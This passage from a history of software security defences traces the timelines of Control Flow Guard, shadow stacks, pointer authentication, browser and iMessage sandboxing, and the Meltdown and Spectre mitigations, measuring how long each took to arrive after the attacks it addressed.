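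A public bypass appeared after about four months. Core Security's *Exploiting CVE-2015-0311, Part II* (2020) showed that an attacker could get past Control Flow Guard using a bug in Adobe's Flash Player. The copy on the firm's website is dated 2020, but Vumetric's entry for the article (2015), in a log of security news, records a link to it on 25 March 2015. The article also gives good evidence that the defence was worth having. Core Security had published an exploit for the same bug on Windows 7 earlier that month, and Control Flow Guard stopped it from working on the updated Windows 8.1.

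In 2018 Microsoft stopped paying researchers for Control Flow Guard bypasses, and by 2019 it was working on a stricter successor, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*. Many attackers had already stopped trying to bypass Control Flow Guard and gone back to changing return addresses, which it did not check, as McGarr (2025) recounts in *Out Of Control KCFG And KCET*.

### The shadow stack

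A shadow stack is a second stack that holds only copies of return addresses, in memory that ordinary instructions cannot change. Each time the program calls a function, the processor writes the return address to both stacks. When the function finishes, the processor compares the two addresses. If they differ, it raises an error, and on Windows the kernel then ends the program. Unlike a canary, a shadow stack catches an attacker who writes directly to the return address instead of overrunning a buffer to reach it.

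Microsoft first tried to build a shadow stack in software, under the name Return Flow Guard. Unusually, its designers were the company's red team, whose normal job is to attack Windows and report what they find. TechRepublic's *Windows 10 security*, a 2020 article based on interviews with Microsoft staff, explains that the designers hid the shadow stack in the enormous address space of a 64-bit program and surrounded it with inaccessible pages, so that anyone searching for it would probably crash the program before finding it.

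The same team then attacked its own design and found a race condition, a flaw that depends on the order in which two things happen. Microsoft's *A quick introduction to return address protection technologies* (2024) describes the general problem. On x86 processors, a call puts the return address into ordinary memory, and a software shadow stack can copy it only after the called function has begun. An attacker can alter the address before it is copied, and the shadow stack may then record the wrong one. Attackers could also reliably find the hidden stack, according to Sun's *How to Survive the Hardware Assisted Control Flow Integrity Enforcement*, and Microsoft dropped the project.

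The decision not to ship Return Flow Guard seems reasonable, although it left Windows programs without this kind of protection for several more years. Stack canaries had known gaps but still stopped most attacks of their day. After a decade of hardening, the remaining attackers were more skilled, and Return Flow Guard would have added work to every function for a check those attackers could bypass.

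Hardware closes the gap because the processor makes both copies of the return address as part of the call. Intel and Microsoft worked on the design together, and Intel published the specification in 2016. The first processors to include it, the Tiger Lake laptop family, came out in 2020. Microsoft began supporting the design in Windows 10 version 1903 in 2019 and finished the support for ordinary programs in 2020, as Windows Internals' *R.I.P ROP* describes.

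Android had a shadow stack for its kernel in October 2019, before Intel's was available. Phones mostly use Arm processors, which first put the return address in a register (a small store inside the processor) instead of in memory, so the race condition that defeated Return Flow Guard doesn't arise in the same form.

On Windows, the new protection again covered Microsoft's own code first. In *Understanding Hardware-enforced Stack Protection*, Pulapaka (2020) says that other developers would have to opt in, so that they could test their programs with the protection on before releasing them that way. Pulapaka, who managed the Windows kernel team, told TechRepublic that 99% of the software world would probably not need special testing. The likely exceptions were debuggers, copy protection, anti-cheat systems for games and other software that uses its own stack in unusual ways.

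The exceptions seem to have mattered more in the kernel. In June 2025 Jullian and Aulnette, in *Analyzing the Windows kernel shadow stack mitigation*, reported that the kernel's shadow stack was still off by default in Windows 11, even on computers that met its requirements. They thought this was probably for compatibility. Drivers are programs that let Windows operate hardware, and some companies' drivers deliberately alter their own return addresses to make their code harder for outsiders to study, which a shadow stack would treat as an attack.

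### Pointer authentication

In October 2016, Arm announced pointer authentication as part of version 8.3 of its processor architecture. The processor attaches a short code to a pointer instead of keeping a second copy of it. Only someone with a secret key should be able to produce the code.

The method relies on some spare room. A pointer on a 64-bit processor occupies 64 bits, but real systems use much less memory than 64 bits could address, so the top bits of each pointer are free. Clang's *Pointer Authentication*, the compiler's documentation, explains what happens next:

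1. The operating system loads secret keys of 128 bits each into special registers in the processor. Ordinary programs can use these keys but cannot read them.
2. When a program creates a pointer to code, the processor computes a code from the pointer, a key and a third number called the context value. It stores the result in the pointer's unused bits. This is called signing.
3. Before the program jumps to that location, the processor repeats the computation with the same key and context value and compares the results.
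4. If they match, the processor removes the code and the program carries on. If they don't, the program either stops at once or is left with a pointer that will crash it on use.

The context value stops an attacker from copying a correctly signed pointer to another place, because the pointer fails the check if the context value there is different. The value might be the address where the pointer is stored, or a number derived from the type of function the pointer refers to. The program must recompute it each time, since an attacker could alter a stored copy along with the pointer.

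Pointer authentication withstands leaks better than randomization does. An attacker who learns one randomized address can often calculate many others, but reading any number of signed pointers should not make it easier to forge a new one. A forged pointer could still pass by luck, because the authentication code has to fit into a limited number of spare bits. The documentation describes pointer authentication as a "probabilistic mitigation rather than a perfect one".

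Apple shipped pointer authentication in September 2018, in the A12 chip of the iPhone XS, and turned it on by default. In February 2019 Azad, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, published what seems to be the first public bypass, which let an attacker who could already read and write the iPhone kernel's memory forge valid codes for kernel pointers. Apple had already mostly fixed the weakness in iOS 12.1.3.

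Macs gained pointer authentication in November 2020, when Apple began to replace Intel's processors with its own. Developers outside Apple have had less use of it, and Clang's documentation still describes arm64e, Apple's program format for it, as not fully stable. Linux has let programs use pointer authentication on Arm since 2019 and Intel's shadow stack since 2023, but each protects a program only if someone builds the program for it and switches it on. Android has relied more on Clang's version of control-flow integrity, which it has used in some programs since 2017 and in the kernel since 2019.

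### The intervals

The table measures intervals from two events, the return-to-libc attack of August 1997 and Shacham's 2007 paper. Intervals are approximate where only the year of a release is certain.

| Defence | Released | Since return-to-libc | Relative to the 2007 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address randomization in PaX | July 2001 | 3 years 11 months | 6 years before |
| Address randomization in OpenBSD 3.4 | November 2003 | 6 years 3 months | 4 years before |
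| Address randomization in Linux 2.6.12 | 2005 | 8 years | 2 years before |
| Address randomization in Windows Vista | January 2007 | 9 years 5 months | Same year |
| Address randomization in iOS 4.3 | March 2011 | 13 years 7 months | 4 years after |
| Full address randomization in Mac OS X | 2011 | 14 years | 4 years after |
| Full address randomization in Android 4.1 | July 2012 | 14 years 11 months | 5 years after |
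| Control Flow Guard in Windows | November 2014 | 17 years 3 months | 7 years after |
| Pointer authentication in iPhones | September 2018 | 21 years 1 month | 11 years after |
| Shadow stack in Windows 10 (opt-in) | 2020 | 23 years | 13 years after |

For address randomization, 1997 is the better starting date because return-to-libc attacks already depended on knowing the library's address. The invention lag was 3 years 11 months and the shipping lag to Windows was 5 years 6 months, for a total of 9 years 5 months. Linux users waited about a year and a half less.

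Control-flow integrity has an invention lag of minus two years when counted from 2007, because the defence is older than the attack. Counted from 1997, the lag is about eight years. Microsoft then took another nine years to ship Control Flow Guard. TechRepublic dates Microsoft's work on the problem to around 2012, so about seven of those nine years passed before the company seriously began. The difficulty of drawing an exact map does not explain those seven years very well, since Microsoft eventually shipped without one.

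Seven years also understates the delay for return-oriented programming itself, which works by changing return addresses, because Control Flow Guard does not check those. The iPhone XS, released eleven years after Shacham's paper, seems to have been the first mainstream product to check return addresses by default in a way that would also catch a direct overwrite. Windows had a comparable check after thirteen years, but only for programs that opted in and computers with new processors. For the Windows kernel, the delay had reached about eighteen years by June 2025 and had not ended.

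Arm's hardware defence went from specification to iPhones in 1 year 11 months, while Intel's took about four years to reach PCs and was then optional for most software. Apple designs both the chip and the operating system, so it can decide on its own when to turn a defence on. Microsoft had to wait for Intel and AMD to release chips that supported it, and then for users to buy new computers.

### What the bypasses cost attackers

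By a strict measure, address randomization lasted five months, Control Flow Guard four, and pointer authentication on the iPhone five. On those figures alone, these defences look no better than the canaries of the 1990s.

The bypasses were not equally useful to an attacker, however. Azad's required the ability to read and write kernel memory, which on an older iPhone would already have brought an attacker close to running code of their choice in the kernel. Core Security had to rework an exploit that was only weeks old. According to TechRepublic, several important zero-day attacks that worked on Windows 7 failed on Windows 10 because of Control Flow Guard. The article relies heavily on Microsoft's staff, who had reason to present the feature favourably, but Core Security had no such reason and its experience also suggests that the feature made attacks harder.

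Dave Weston, then Microsoft's director of operating system security, told TechRepublic he thought the shadow stack, combined with Control Flow Guard and two features that keep unapproved code out of a program, would stop most of the techniques attackers were then using. Microsoft also knew that an exploit could get past all four defenses by corrupting only data. Weston compared writing one to "open heart surgery".

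A data-only attack leaves every pointer to code unchanged. It changes a value the program uses to make a decision, so the program follows a path its programmers wrote, but for the wrong person or at the wrong time. Every jump is one the control-flow checks allow, every return address matches its saved copy, and every pointer signature is valid. Ammar and colleagues treat data-only attacks as one of the two main kinds of code reuse, alongside attacks that redirect the program. The weakness is old, since the overflow into a "logged in" marker that Bellovin recalled in 1997 was a data-only attack.

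*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) argues that protecting the stack and restricting calls through pointers can together contain code reuse in existing programs with little slowdown. That seems plausible for attacks that need to redirect a program's execution, and both protections are now available in ordinary computers and phones. Data is much less well protected. Clang signs return addresses, function pointers and a few especially sensitive data pointers, but it leaves pointers to ordinary data unsigned unless a programmer requests otherwise.

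## Browser takeovers: sandboxing

Canaries, randomization and control-flow checks are meant to keep an attacker from taking over a program. Sandbox designers expect some takeovers to succeed, so they try to limit what a compromised program can do. Web browsers need this more than most software because they constantly process content from untrusted sources.

### One program with all the user's powers

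From Mosaic in 1993 until the late 2000s, most browsers ran as a single protection domain, meaning every part had the same permissions. As Barth, Jackson and Reis explain in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, the code that decoded pictures had the same permissions as the code that saved downloads, and on a typical PC it could do anything the user could do. One bug in a picture decoder could therefore let an attacker read the user's documents or install software that remained after the browser closed.

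On 14 January 1998 a member of the hacker group L0pht, who signed as dildog, reported such a bug in Internet Explorer 4. According to *L0pht Security Advisory* (1998), the code that read HTML, the language of web pages, had a buffer overflow, so viewing a page could run an attacker's program on Windows 95 or Windows NT. The same author had reported a similar overflow on Windows 95 two months earlier, in *L0pht Advisory* (1997). The delay was around ten years from either date.

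By 2006 criminals were exploiting browser bugs on a large scale. *The Ghost In The Browser*, a 2007 Google study by Provos, McNamee and colleagues, measured how often web pages installed software without the visitor's knowledge, which it called a drive-by download. The team used simple automatic rules to pick out suspicious addresses from the billions of pages Google had already copied for its search engine. They then opened about 4.5 million of these addresses in Internet Explorer on virtual machines (simulated computers) and watched for new programs and altered files.

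Over twelve months from March 2006, about 450,000 of those addresses produced drive-by downloads, and another 700,000 seemed malicious, but with less certainty. The 450,000 were 10% of the pages tested, but the team had selected those pages because they looked suspicious, so 10% is not an estimate for the whole web.

Avoiding disreputable websites gave little protection. Provos and colleagues describe a free visitor counter that one site had displayed since 2002 and that began attacking visitors in 2006. An advertisement on a video site led through three American advertising companies and a Russian one to a server full of exploits. Home routers and web proxies did not stop these attacks, because the victim's own browser fetched the exploits.

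### How a sandbox works

An operating system runs each program as one or more processes and keeps each process's memory separate. A browser maker can use this separation to put the risky work in a process with almost no permissions. Google's Chrome did this from its first release in September 2008.

In Chrome, a process called the rendering engine reads a page's HTML, decodes its images and runs its scripts. The browser process holds the passwords and cookies (small files that keep a user logged in to a website) and handles access to the network and the disk. To get anything from outside its own process, the engine must send a request to the browser process, which accepts only a limited set of requests and checks each one. A privileged process in this role is called a broker.

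When a website asks for a photo, the engine cannot search the disk for one. The browser process displays the list of files, the user picks a photo, and the browser process then lets that engine upload only that file. The two divide the work even for a website's small icon. The browser process downloads the icon, and the engine decodes it and returns plain pixels.

The operating system has to enforce the split between the engine and the broker, because otherwise an attacker who had taken over the engine could ignore the broker. On Windows, each process carries an access token, which Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) compares to an ID card, and Windows checks the token whenever the process tries to open a file. Chrome removes every privilege from the engine's token and adds a second check against a list that contains only a user with no permissions. Nearly every attempt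 to open a file then fails, whatever code the engine is running. Chrome also puts the engine on a separate desktop, where it can't see the user's screen or keystrokes.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008, and worked out which part of Chrome each would have been in. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70%) would have been in the sandboxed engine and 11 in the browser process. Five did not fit the classification.

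The paper calls such counts an imperfect measure, partly because a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. The figures also come from browsers without Chrome's sandbox, where attackers had no particular reason to look for bugs outside the rendering engine. It is safer to read the 70% as the share of serious bugs that would no longer have been enough on their own than as the share of attacks that would have stopped.

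Chrome's developers got a small test of the sandbox after building it but before the first public release, when they learned of a flaw in how the engine read one type of document. The flaw let a malicious page request files it should not see. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk, although nobody had designed it with that bug in mind, but it passed on requests for pages from other websites.

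### From Janus to Firefox

The idea of sandboxing programs that handle web content predates the Internet Explorer advisory. In July 1996, *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley. Browsers then passed many kinds of file to separate viewers called helper applications. Older versions of one viewer had let a malicious document read or write the user's files.

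Goldberg and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite all the helpers securely, and called patching them one bug at a time "a losing battle". Janus instead monitored a helper's system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and blocked any that its rules did not explicitly allow. It used a debugging facility in Sun's Solaris, so neither the helper nor the operating system had to change, and the loss of speed was negligible. Brewer (1998), one of its designers, described the aim in *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems* as "safety not correctness", meaning that the program could be broken as long as it could not hurt anything. Developers now apply the same principle to AI agents.

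If Janus counts as the first working defence, the invention lag is minus eighteen months. Counting it is somewhat generous, because Janus confined viewers and not the browser. A viewer needs little more than a file and a window, whereas a browser also needs the network, saved passwords and a place to put downloads. Barth and colleagues mention a later VMware product that ran all of Firefox in a virtual machine, which protected the user's files but also prevented the user from uploading a photo.

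Since about 2001, researchers had been building prototype browsers split into separate parts, but these broke too many websites. The OP browser, for example, would not have worked with Gmail. Chrome's designers accepted weaker separation to keep websites working, and checked the result by visiting each of the 500 most popular sites by hand.

Microsoft was the first to release a sandboxed browser to the public. Microsoft (2017), a post by Crispin Cowan, who had earlier led the development of StackGuard, calls Internet Explorer 7's Protected Mode "the first web browser sandbox". It worked only on Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Protected Mode limited the browser's ability to write to the user's files but not its ability to read them, so an attacker could still steal private documents. Softpedia (2011) omits Protected Mode and describes Safari as the second browser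 to have a sandbox, after Chrome.

| Sandbox | Released | Since the January 1998 advisory | Since Janus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 Protected Mode, on Vista | January 2007 | 9 years | 10 years 6 months |
| Chrome, on Windows | September 2008 | 10 years 8 months | 12 years 2 months |
| Safari 5.1, on Mac OS X Lion | July 2011 | 13 years 6 months | 15 years |
| Internet Explorer 10 Enhanced Protected Mode (optional) | October 2012 | 14 years 9 months | 16 years 3 months |
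| Microsoft Edge | July 2015 | 17 years 6 months | 19 years |
| Firefox 50, on Windows | November 2016 | 18 years 10 months | 20 years 4 months |

The total lag is nine years for a partial defence in the most widely used browser, or ten years eight months for a fuller one in a new browser that few people had installed. Firefox users on Windows waited nearly nineteen years for a sandbox for web pages, and the first one was weak. Mozilla's *Update on Multi-Process Firefox* describes it as groundwork, "not yet hardened".

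Part of the delay was unavoidable, because Windows 95 and its immediate successors for home users lacked the access tokens on which Chrome's sandbox depends. Windows XP brought them to ordinary PCs in October 2001, and Chrome's sandbox worked on XP, so the necessary parts were on people's computers for almost seven years before Chrome used them. Microsoft released no major new version of Internet Explorer for five of those years. Most of the worms that alarmed the company between 2001 and 2003 spread mainly through server software or Windows' own network services, and browser security probably seemed less urgent until drive-by downloads became common.

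### Why older browsers needed a redesign

Non-executable memory could be added to an existing program with a compiler option or a change to Windows. A sandbox like Chrome's first required splitting the browser into separate processes, and third-party software depended on the browser running as a single process.

Firefox had the most trouble because of its add-ons, small programs by outside developers that change how the browser works. Mozilla's *The “Why” of Electrolysis* (2016) explains that add-ons originally had direct access to both the browser and the contents of web pages. Once the browser and web pages ran in separate processes, an add-on had to send messages between them and wait for replies, and developers had to rewrite many add-ons. Mozilla built temporary substitutes for the old direct access, but these could make the browser slower than before.

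Mozilla began splitting Firefox into separate processes in 2009, suspended the work in 2011 and resumed it in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015). It moved plug-ins, the programs that played video and games inside web pages, into their own process in June 2010. Web pages followed six years later, in August 2016, when Mozilla turned on the split for 1% of the users it judged ready, according to Dotzler and Lassey's *What's Next for Multi-process Firefox* (2016). Mozilla intended to reach about half of all users of that version. Most of the others had to wait until Mozilla had tested their add-ons or the add-ons' makers had updated them.

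Splitting Firefox into separate processes only prepared it for sandboxing. In June 2017, when Firefox began running several processes for web pages, Mozilla's *Firefox 54* still described secure sandboxing as "in the future". Mozilla then tightened the restrictions over successive versions. In May 2018, it stopped the processes that handled web pages on Linux from connecting directly to the internet, according to *Pascutto* (2018), a notice on the news site LWN.net.

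Apple also had to rebuild Safari's underlying code. In April 2010 it announced WebKit2, a version designed for separate processes, according to MacRumors' *Mac OS X Lion's Safari is Snappier and More Stable* (2011). Safari 5.1 shipped with it fifteen months later. Roben, an Apple engineer, confirmed in *Does Safari 5.1 use WebKit2?* (2011) that Safari 5.1 used WebKit2 on every platform, but only Mac OS X Lion users got the sandbox, because Safari relied on technology in the new operating system.

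Sandboxing Chrome broke no add-ons because the browser's first release could not run any. Google also adapted an existing rendering engine, Apple's WebKit, and put the whole engine in the sandbox as a unit that took in web pages and produced pictures of them. So a new browser's advantage came less from new code than from having no outside developers who relied on the old arrangement.

The largest hole in Chrome's sandbox came from older software that the new browser had to support. Existing plug-ins, such as Adobe's Flash Player, had been written to run with full access to the computer, so by default Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges. An experimental option put them inside the sandbox, at the risk of breaking them.

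ActiveX, an old system for adding programs to web pages, made it harder for Microsoft to sandbox its browser. Internet Explorer's Enhanced Protected Mode used a stronger kind of sandbox introduced with Windows 8, but older ActiveX controls could not run in it, so Microsoft made the mode optional. Edge did not support ActiveX, so Microsoft could keep the whole browser in sandboxes from the start.

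### What the first sandboxes left exposed

Chrome's sandbox protected the user's computer much better than it protected the user's online accounts. The browser process let any rendering engine act for any website, so an attacker who took over an engine could do the same. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could obtain every site's cookies and read the passwords saved in the browser. Chrome began separating websites from one another by default only in 2018, after the Spectre attacks.

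The design also added no protection against phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing their passwords, or against an attacker who used the browser to reach web servers inside a company's network. Windows could not protect files on many USB drives, because their older format did not record who was allowed to read each file.

These were large omissions even in 2008 for someone whose email and bank account were online. But the designers chose their target sensibly, because the drive-by downloads that Provos and colleagues counted worked by installing software, which the sandbox made difficult.

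An attacker could also target the broker, which has the permissions the sandboxed process lacks and, like any program, can have bugs. Cowan compares this to an inmate who mugs a prison guard and leaves in the guard's uniform. Of the eleven serious bugs that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser process, eight came from passing requests to the operating system without checking them properly. They doubted that more sandboxing would help, since the browser must make such requests at some point.

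Browser makers can give attackers fewer brokers to choose from. In 2017 Microsoft removed most of the general permissions from Edge's sandbox, then restored only those that web pages needed. The change cut access to two large families of Windows functions by 90% and to hardware devices by 40%. These figures measure how much an attacker could reach, and Cowan did not claim that attacks would fall by the same proportion.

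### BlastDoor, a faster case

Apple's iMessage had much the same weakness as an early browser. iPhones automatically processed messages from strangers, so an attack could succeed without the victim doing anything (a "zero-click" attack). Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero demonstrated one in a talk in December 2019. Groß (2020), published the following month, explains in detail how someone who knew only a phone number or email address could take control of an iPhone within minutes. Apple had patched the bug he exploited in August 2019, but Groß also suggested general changes that would make similar attacks harder.

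Apple released several such changes with iOS 14 in September 2020. The main one was BlastDoor, a separate process that took over nearly all the work of interpreting incoming messages. Groß (2021) found that BlastDoor had no network access and almost no access to files. Apple wrote much of it in Swift, a language that prevents most memory corruption.

iOS 14 also made the phone wait longer after each crash before restarting the message-handling processes, up to a limit of 20 minutes. An attack that depended on repeated guesses would then take hours instead of minutes. PaX's developers had recommended a response to repeated crashes long before.

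Schneier (2021) notes in *New iMessage Security Features* that Apple did not document these changes. They became public in January 2021, after Groß spent about a week reverse-engineering the software. Groß judged them "probably very close to the best that could've been done" without breaking compatibility.

There is some evidence that iOS 14's new defenses worked for a while. For *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021), Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, examined the phones of nine Bahraini activists. Attackers had infected the phones with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In the summer of 2020, NSO's customers were using a zero-click iMessage exploit, which required no action from the victim. Shortly after one activist installed iOS 14 that September, the activist received a fake parcel notification with a link to click, which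 suggests that the older exploit no longer worked. Groß lists several possible reasons, including BlastDoor, but Apple may simply have removed the bug while rewriting the code.

From February 2021 Citizen Lab saw a new zero-click exploit, which it named FORCEDENTRY because it got round the BlastDoor sandbox. The exploit worked because Apple had left some image processing outside the sandbox. Beer and Groß (2021) estimate that this exposed more than 20 image decoders and probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send a message. Apple moved the processing that FORCEDENTRY had exploited into BlastDoor with iOS 15, released on 20 September 2021.

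| Event | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Groß's talk | December 2019 | |
| BlastDoor released in iOS 14 | September 2020 | 9 months after the talk |
| FORCEDENTRY first seen in use | February 2021 | 5 months after BlastDoor |
| Citizen Lab makes FORCEDENTRY public | August 2021 | 11 months after BlastDoor |
| iOS 15 moves the exposed processing into BlastDoor | September 2021 | 1 month after publication |

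BlastDoor held for eleven months if measured to the date its bypass was published, but it protected the people NSO's customers were targeting for no more than five months.

Apple released its iMessage sandbox nine months after the talk, a small fraction of the time browsers took. It could move faster because it owned the messaging program, the operating system and the message format, and did not have to wait for thousands of add-on developers. It also didn't have to invent the technique, which browser makers had been using for more than a decade. Counting from the talk somewhat understates Apple's delay, though. iMessage launched in October 2011, so its users went nearly nine years without so tight a sandbox, even though Chrome had shown how to build one before iMessage existed.

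Zero-click attacks continued after BlastDoor. In September 2023, Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* reported one that attackers were using to install Pegasus on up-to-date iPhones. Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode would have blocked it, but that setting is optional and disables some of the phone's features, and most people leave it off.

### Browser sandboxes in 2026

Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox now all sandbox web pages by default. Microsoft rebuilt Edge on Chromium in 2020, so descendants of Google's 2008 design protect most people who browse on a desktop. The security hole created by plug-ins largely closed when browser makers stopped supporting Flash around the end of 2020.

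A bug in the rendering engine is still useful to an attacker who wants something inside the browser, but reaching the rest of the computer usually takes another bug, in a broker or in the operating system's kernel. The Chrome team said in 2008 that it could not protect users against flaws in Windows' security model, and browser sandboxes still depend on the operating system's security. Browser makers can reduce that dependence by limiting which parts of the kernel a sandboxed process can call. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox* says Mozilla added such a filter to its former phone operating system because attacks through kernel bugs were "relatively common", and Firefox uses one on Linux.

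## Spectre and Meltdown: separating kernel memory and websites

A sandbox works only if the processor keeps each program out of other programs' memory. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that bypassed this protection on most computers then in use, without needing a software bug. The main defences reached most desktop users within about six months. Engineers had already spent years building them against other threats, and the researchers had warned manufacturers in advance.

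### Speculative execution

A processor can carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. If a program needs that value to choose between two paths, the processor predicts the path and starts on it instead of waiting, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. Processors also run instructions out of order, so they may start using data before they finish checking that the program is allowed to have it.

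Work that a processor discards still leaves traces, chiefly in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Meltdown and Spectre both recover secrets from these traces, which chip designers had assumed was impossible.

Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. On Linux and Macs, this included all of the computer's physical memory, so the program could also read other programs' passwords and documents. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues copied memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second (*Meltdown*, 2018). Spectre was especially dangerous to programs that run other people's code, such as browsers, because that code could read whatever else the program held in memory. An attacker had to tailor Spectre to each victim program, but it worked on a wider range of processors than Meltdown.

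Nobody seems to have established how old the flaw was. Lipp and colleagues confirmed Meltdown on Intel designs going back to 2010. But Intel's PC processors had executed instructions out of order since the Pentium Pro of 1995, so the flaw may have been about two decades old.

### Six months of private notice

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero discovered the flaw in June 2017, according to *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, a set of slides by Reis, the engineer who led Chrome's response. Two other teams, at Graz University of Technology and the security company Cyberus Technology, found Meltdown independently and then wrote the Meltdown paper together. Manufacturers worked on defences in secret for about six months before the finders published. Under this arrangement, known as coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the companies that can fix a problem and delays publication to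 give them time. Project Zero's usual deadline is 90 days, so the companies had about twice as long as normal.

The delay was risky because three teams had found Meltdown separately, and a fourth might have done so and told nobody. An attack using Meltdown would also have been hard to notice. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 article on the iPhone's defences, points out that speculative attacks never make a system crash or visibly misbehave.

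### Kernel page-table isolation

Before 2018, operating systems usually kept the kernel in every program's address space, the range of memory locations the program can refer to. They marked the kernel's pages as off limits and relied on the processor to enforce the marking. Sharing the address space saved time because the processor did not have to switch address spaces whenever a program called the kernel. Meltdown showed that the marking was not enough to protect kernel memory.

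Kernel page-table isolation gives each process two page tables, which are the lists a processor uses to find the physical memory behind each address. While the program runs, the processor uses a table that omits nearly all of the kernel, so Meltdown cannot reach the omitted memory. When the program calls the kernel, a small piece of code that appears in both tables switches to the full one, then switches back when the kernel has finished.

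The design came from KAISER, a research system that *KASLR is Dead* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) presented as a solution to a lesser problem. Kernels randomize their location in memory, as programs do, and since 2013 several attacks had worked out that location from small differences in the processor's timing, though they did not reveal the kernel's contents. Researchers had already proposed removing the kernel from programs' address spaces, but some of them suspected that constantly switching between address spaces would be too slow, and a complete separation would have required rewriting large parts of Linux. KAISER avoided the rewrite by leaving a small part of the kernel in each program's address space.

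Gruss (2017) posted the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017, about a month before Horn's discovery. Lipp and colleagues later found that it also "inadvertently" blocked Meltdown. The developers of Windows, Linux and macOS wrote their own versions during the months of secrecy. *Fallout* (2019), a paper on a later attack, confirms that all major operating systems deployed them.

It was lucky that KAISER existed, but not entirely a coincidence. Four of its six authors also worked on the Meltdown paper, so some of the people who had studied the minor leak also helped find the major one.

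KAISER was published eight months before Meltdown, so its invention lag against that attack is minus eight months. Its lag against the 2013 attack on kernel randomization is about four years. No major operating system had adopted KAISER to protect kernel randomization before Meltdown made adoption urgent.

KAISER slowed programs by only 0.28% in its original tests, all on one recent model of Intel processor. A Linux developer tried it on an older Intel server chip and found that compiling a kernel in a virtual machine took about 10% longer. Gruss, one of KAISER's developers, replied that the small figure held "only for very recent platforms". Programs that call the kernel more often also slow down more, because each call requires switching page tables.

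In August 2018, researchers exposed a gap in kernel page-table isolation with an attack called Foreshadow, which showed that some processors could speculatively read memory missing from the table in use. By a strict count, the isolation had held for seven months, although it still protected older chips against Meltdown itself. Intel built resistance to Meltdown into later processors. In 2019, *Fallout* described these as only recently available to ordinary buyers.

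### Site isolation

Removing the kernel from a program's address space did not stop Spectre from reading the program's own memory. This was a serious problem for browsers. Chrome's original sandbox kept web pages away from the user's files, but one process could hold pages from several websites. For example, a malicious page could display another site in a frame, a window within the page. Only the browser's checks then stopped the page from reading the other site's data, and a script using Spectre could bypass them.

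Browser makers first tried two quicker remedies. Attackers usually detected the traces of discarded work by measuring tiny differences in time, so browser makers made their browsers' clocks less precise and disabled a memory-sharing feature that could serve as a clock. They also changed the compilers that translate web pages' scripts, to avoid producing code that Spectre could exploit.

In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) judged both timer restrictions and compiler changes inadequate. Attackers had too many other ways to measure time, and disabling the shared-memory feature disrupted legitimate web applications, including AutoCAD. The compiler changes slowed some work by up to 15% and still could not cover every variant of the attack.

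Site isolation is designed on the assumption that a page's script may read everything in its own process, so the browser keeps other sites' data out of that process. Each process handles pages from only one site, and the operating system keeps the processes apart. Subdomains count as one site, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com may share a process. Chrome's designers chose this looser rule because up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that let subdomains of the same site interact.

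A page and the frames inside it may now run in different processes, although the user still sees one page. Chrome has to draw the pieces separately and combine them. Even to find a word on the page, it has to search in several processes and combine the results without exposing one site's content to another.

Separate processes are not enough, because pages can legitimately request files from other sites. A malicious page could request a private bank statement as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome inspects such responses before delivering them and blocks those that are clearly documents or private data. Many websites label their files wrongly, so Chrome also checks the beginning of each file. This reduced the share of responses it blocked from 20% to less than 1%.

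### A project that began before Spectre

Google formed the site isolation team in 2013, when it split Chrome's rendering engine from Apple's WebKit. The team wanted to protect people's online accounts if an attacker took over a rendering engine, a danger Chrome's designers had acknowledged in 2008. The team had already applied site isolation to browser extensions when Spectre appeared, and Reis recalls that the priority then became "Hurry up and get it ready".

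The full site isolation project took five years, and about 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Google turned site isolation on by default for desktop users in Chrome 67. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) dates the launch to July 2018. By the time of the 2019 paper, it covered all desktop and laptop users of Chrome.

Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation's effect on memory use and loading time over two weeks in October 2018, comparing Windows users with and without the feature. The typical number of page-handling processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, and Chrome's total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. Page loads from the "back" and "forward" buttons slowed more, with some of the fastest taking 28% longer. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, which is not how most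 people browse, the memory increase reached 89% for one page that needed ten processes.

The isolation also helped with the older threat. In the six months before the launch, Chrome received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's data, compared with two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets, but the design makes the drop plausible. Images and video from other sites remained exposed because web pages routinely include them.

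Site isolation took longer to reach phones. Chrome 77 brought it to Android in 2019, but only for sites where users enter passwords, because the Chrome team was worried about the overhead.

Mozilla had no comparable head start. gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* reports that Mozilla was aiming to finish the first groundwork in February 2019, and calls the work "a mammoth project" that needed nearly every Firefox engineering team. Mozilla began enabling Fission for desktop users in November 2021, with Firefox 94. In September 2026, *Branch Target Reuse*, from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, said Firefox had "not yet fully deployed site isolation", so different tabs could still share an address space.

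| Defence | Released | Relative to publication in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| KAISER research code | May 2017 | 8 months before |
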